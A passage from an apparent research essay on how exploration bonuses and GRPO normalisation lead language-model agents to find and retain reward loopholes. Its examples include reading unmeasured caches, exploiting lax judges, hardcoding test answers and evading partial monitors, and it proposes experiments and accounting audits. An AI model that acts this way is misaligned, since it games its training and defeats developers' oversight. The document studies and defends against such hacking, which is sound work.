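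If finding and using the resource takes several steps, a bonus can raise the overall chance by a factor of 20 with a much smaller increase at each step. Suppose the agent has to list a folder, open a file in it and then use the contents. If the bonus makes each step 2.7 times as likely, the whole sequence becomes about 20 times as likely. The factor for a real bonus is unknown, and it could be below 1 if the agent spends its time in a noisy-TV trap.

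An agent earns the bonus for reading a cache only after it has read it, so before the first read the bonus can help only by rewarding steps on the way or by making behaviour more varied. The formula also keeps p fixed, whereas training changes the policy. If entropy collapse makes unusual actions rarer during training, later rollouts add less to the chance of discovery than the formula implies, and a bonus might help just by slowing that decline.

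### One find is rarely enough

A strategy may need to succeed many times before training makes it frequent. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured this directly in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* Some language models used as judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{", as correct. The researchers put 14 patterns of this kind, at known rates, into the fine-tuning data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then trained the model on mathematics problems using GRPO, with a second language model as the judge, and tracked which pattern became the most common.

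Each pattern was scored by multiplying how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the highest-scoring pattern took hold first. The pattern that the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six of those runs.

Each pattern that spread had first been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. In a run without the added patterns, the model produced only five such answers in 76,800 attempts, and none of them spread.

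In the table's last row, where the chance of finding the resource is one in 10,000 per rollout, it would be found about 10 times in 100,000 rollouts without the bonus and 200 times with it. Discovery is nearly certain either way, but 200 is close to the bottom of the range that Lyu and colleagues observed, while 10 is far below it. A bonus could therefore barely change the chance that the resource is found and still determine whether it is kept.

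That comparison is rough. The range comes from one small model and one set of training settings. Training also makes a rewarded strategy more frequent, so the real counts would be higher than 10 and 200. The researchers raised the starting rates by fine-tuning, without an exploration bonus.

Other experiments suggest that the starting rate only partly determines which loopholes a model learns to exploit and how quickly. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, ran GRPO 325 times on coding problems with planted loopholes and recorded when at least half of the rollouts used one. Some models that exploited the loophole more often at the start took longer to reach that point. The order of the problems and the learning rate also affected the timing, and using more rollouts per problem could make it happen sooner. In one environment, programs that were simply wrong but passed the visible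 tests were fairly common at first. Writing the expected answers into the code was much rarer at first but eventually dominated.

GRPO can also lose rare solutions that earn no more than common ones. Using groups of eight sampled responses, *F-GRPO* (2026) compared it with a variant designed to preserve rare correct solutions. On 89 of 97 prompts, ordinary GRPO left the model less likely to produce a set of such solutions.

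### Why a small saving can get a full-sized push

Suppose eight rollouts all complete a task worth 1. Seven use processor time and pay a charge of 0.3, so each earns 0.7. The eighth uses an unmeasured substitute, pays nothing and earns 1.0. The group's average reward is 0.7375 and its standard deviation is 0.0992, so GRPO's push on the eighth rollout, known as its normalised advantage, is:

(1.0 − 0.7375) / 0.0992 = 2.65

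The other seven get −0.38 each.

Now suppose the substitute saves only 0.03, so the eighth rollout earns 0.73. Its lead over the average is ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, and the push is 2.65 again. When one rollout in eight beats seven identical ones, the push is always √7, whatever the size of the gap. (This uses the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. With the sample version, which divides by seven and which Lyu and colleagues used, the push is 2.47.)

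In a group like this, a trivial gap in the resource accounting gets as much reinforcement as a serious one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) similarly notes that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce similar updates to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, even though the differences in quality are much larger in the first set.

Real groups are rarely this uniform. Suppose two of the seven honest rollouts fail the task and still incur the charge, so each earns −0.3. The table shows how much larger the push is on the substitute than on an honest success.

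| Group of eight | Lead when the saving is 0.3 | Lead when the saving is 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight succeed | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Two honest rollouts fail | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The two failures widen the spread of rewards so much that the small saving has little effect. Random variation does something similar. If chance differences give the rewards a standard deviation of 0.1, a rollout that saves 0.03 beats a given honest rollout only 58 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for a saving of 0.3. Training still reinforces the small saving on average, but it would take roughly 50 uses to distinguish that average clearly from noise. A strategy that the agent tries only twice in a run could just as easily become less likely.

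Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when rewards were noisy and close together. In *GDPO* (2026), which rewarded models for both correct tool calls and correct formatting, models trained with the division got the format right about 76 percent of the time, while those trained without it never learned the format.

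A bonus also adds variation to the rewards. If honest rollouts earn anything from 0 to 0.1 for unrelated novelties, a saving of 0.03 can be hard to distinguish from that variation. The weight β is a poor guide to how strongly a bonus affects GRPO training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) points out that an added reward can be small relative to the total and still dominate the policy update after normalisation.

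### When a bonus leads to lasting use

A bonus helps only if its measure of novelty counts the resource as new. Opening the cache earns a bonus if every file counts separately, but little or none if all file reads count as one kind of action, which the agent has already done thousands of times.

Even then, the agent may collect its bonus elsewhere, as in the alarm world. In another small world from Viteri and colleagues, every policy that maximises the variety of states visited has the agent pick an uninformative state at random and stay there.

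For the system to keep using the resource, doing so must also earn more reward than honest work once the bonus has faded. Suppose using it earns 0.02 less than honest work without the bonus, and the weighted bonus is 0.1/√n on the nth use. The bonus makes up the difference for the first 25 uses. After that, training should favour honest work again.

GRPO might not return the agent to honest work if the agent has nearly stopped doing it. If the agent uses the resource in 99 percent of rollouts, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no honest rollout for GRPO to compare with the others, but the remaining 8 percent would still push the agent back towards honest work. At 99.99 percent, fewer than one group in 1,000 would contain an honest rollout, and recovery could take longer than the run. Twenty-five uses with a bonus probably wouldn't take an agent that far, given the hundreds of successes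 in the judge experiment, but a larger or more slowly fading bonus might.

Penalizing the use of measured resources gives the agent a reason to switch to an unmeasured substitute. In the example, the 0.3 penalty creates the entire difference in reward. Without it, the honest rollouts and the substitute would all earn 1.0, and the agent would have no reason to switch. This incentive exists with or without an exploration bonus, which can only make the agent more likely to try the substitute.

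Penalties for detected exploits can work in the same way. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used six toy environments in which a monitor caught only some forms of an exploit. Penalising the forms it caught did not suppress the others. The researchers had tuned the environments to produce this result, so it shows that the problem can occur but is only weak evidence of how common it is.

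A resource can also pay without any charge. Thompson's unconnected chip cells, for instance, improved the task score itself.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the exception mentioned earlier, in which extra reward along the way never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and rewards the agent for changes in it:

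extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. If γ is 1, the starting folder has a potential of 0 and the cache folder has a potential of 0.5, then entering the cache folder earns 0.5 and leaving it loses 0.5. An agent that goes in and out a hundred times therefore gains nothing.

Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total bonus depends only on the first and last states. If every final state has a potential of 0, all policies get the same total bonus from a given start, and their ranking stays the same.

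Ng and colleagues also proved that other kinds of added reward can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. The points for targets in CoastRunners had this effect.

Ordinary exploration bonuses usually don't cancel out in this way. A count bonus rewards the agent for reading the cache, with no matching deduction later. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to convert such bonuses into ones that do cancel out. In the simplest version, the agent receives the bonus as usual and loses the accumulated amount at the last step of the episode. In two small test environments, the conversion stopped agents from settling on a worse policy.

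In the opening example, the conversion would take back the 0.10 bonus for the first cache read, so the rollout would earn 0.98 instead of 1.08, while honest computation would still earn 0.60. The conversion doesn't change which policy is best under the reward as written, and if the accounting misses cache reads, that policy reads the cache. Similarly, Osei's cleaning robot trained with potential-based shaping throughout but still learned to cover dirt when there was no penalty for covering it.

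A potential-based shaping bonus can still affect what an agent discovers. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that certain learners make the same updates with this kind of bonus as they would without it if they started with different estimates of how good each action is. Optimistic starting estimates make an agent try more actions early on, without changing which actions are best.

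Many language-model agents would lose even that benefit. If GRPO scores each rollout by its total reward, and training deducts the whole bonus at the end, the bonus adds zero to every score. The conversion can guide exploration only if training gives credit to individual steps.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test the effect directly by planting a resource whose rarity they know. For example, they could put a coding agent in a sandbox with a cache of finished work that the prompt doesn't mention. Every run would include a penalty for processor time. The researchers would then switch the exploration bonus and the penalty for reading the cache on or off separately.

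| | Cache reads are free | Cache reads cost more than they save |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | How often does ordinary training find and keep the cache? | Does the charge prevent lasting use? |
| Bonus | Does the bonus raise either rate? | Can the bonus sustain reads that no longer pay? |

Two separate runs with no penalty for processor time, one with the bonus and one without, would show how much that penalty pushes the agent towards the cache.

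Plain sampling would take far too many rollouts to estimate a very small p, but researchers can measure each step separately. If the agent lists the right folder in one of 50 rollouts, opens the cache in one of 50 rollouts that start from there, and uses its contents in one of 40 rollouts that start with the cache open, the chance of the full sequence is one in 100,000. A few thousand rollouts from each starting point would give a reasonable estimate.

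That level of rarity is also a good choice for the test. With 100,000 rollouts per run, a bonus that doubled p would raise the chance of discovery in a run from 63 to 86 percent, and about 50 runs in each cell of the table would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the cache were ten times rarer, an equally reliable test would need about 250 runs per cell.

Deng and colleagues carried out 325 runs, averaging about 59,000 rollouts each, on models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, so two hundred runs is a lot but feasible. A handful would not be enough. When they used five runs to predict the typical timing of exploitation in other runs with identical settings, the error averaged 24 percent.

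The researchers should match the number of rollouts and also report the number of tool calls, because a bonus might simply lead to longer attempts. They should log every use of the cache, including uses that disappear later in training. They could count the cache as retained if it is used in at least half of the final rollouts.

The bonus could raise the retention rate just by causing earlier discovery, which leaves more time for reinforcement. To isolate retention, the researchers could start a second set of runs from a model that already uses the cache at a low, known rate, as the judge experiment did with its patterns.

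After the main training, researchers would remove the bonus and train every model for the same further period. If cache use persists when reads are not counted against the model but disappears when they are, the failure to count reads is probably what sustains it. If cache use fades in both cases, the bonus was probably the main reason for it.

Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. Some runs could assign bonuses of the same sizes to rollouts at random, to separate the effect of rewarding novelty from the effect of adding noise to the reward. The sandbox could also contain an equally rare shortcut that the designers approve of, to test whether the bonus favours unmeasured resources in particular.

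### Using exploration to check the accounting

Before the real training, a developer could run a strongly exploring agent to look for useful resources that the training setup fails to count against the agent. Separate logs would record which files the agent opened, which machines it contacted and how much processor time the whole system used. Any resource that improved the agent's results without being counted would reveal a gap for the developer to fix.

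The judge experiment suggests a way to decide which gaps are urgent. Lyu and colleagues estimated how often the starting model used each pattern from 4,000 samples, about 5 percent as many responses as in one training run. In each of four further runs, they blocked one pattern and recorded a prediction of which other pattern would take over first. Three of the four predictions were right. Their method needs a starting list of possible exploits, which an exploring agent could help supply.

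An audit that found no use of a resource would be only modestly reassuring. If 100,000 audit rollouts contain no uses, the true rate could still be about one in 33,000 (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), and a real training run of a million rollouts could then contain around 30. The exploring agent would presumably find the resource more often than the agent in real training, which would make the result more reassuring, but nobody would know how much more often if the audit had missed the resource.

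The audit also can't reveal a resource that neither the charges nor the separate logs record. File and network logs, for example, would not have explained Layzell's radios. ROME's mining was discovered because a firewall outside the training reward flagged the traffic.

After a developer closes one gap, the model may learn to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had taken over first in each of two earlier runs. In runs of 300 steps, a different pattern then took over, only 10 steps later than the original had in one case and 20 steps later in the other. A developer would have to repeat the audit after each repair, and after switching to a more capable model that might find resources the old one couldn't use.

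An agent rewarded for trying unfamiliar actions could also do damage during the audit, so it should run on an isolated copy of the system, with no credentials or connections that work outside it. The developer should then discard the trained model and keep the audit records out of later training data, since a model trained on them might be able to exploit the gaps from the start of the real run.
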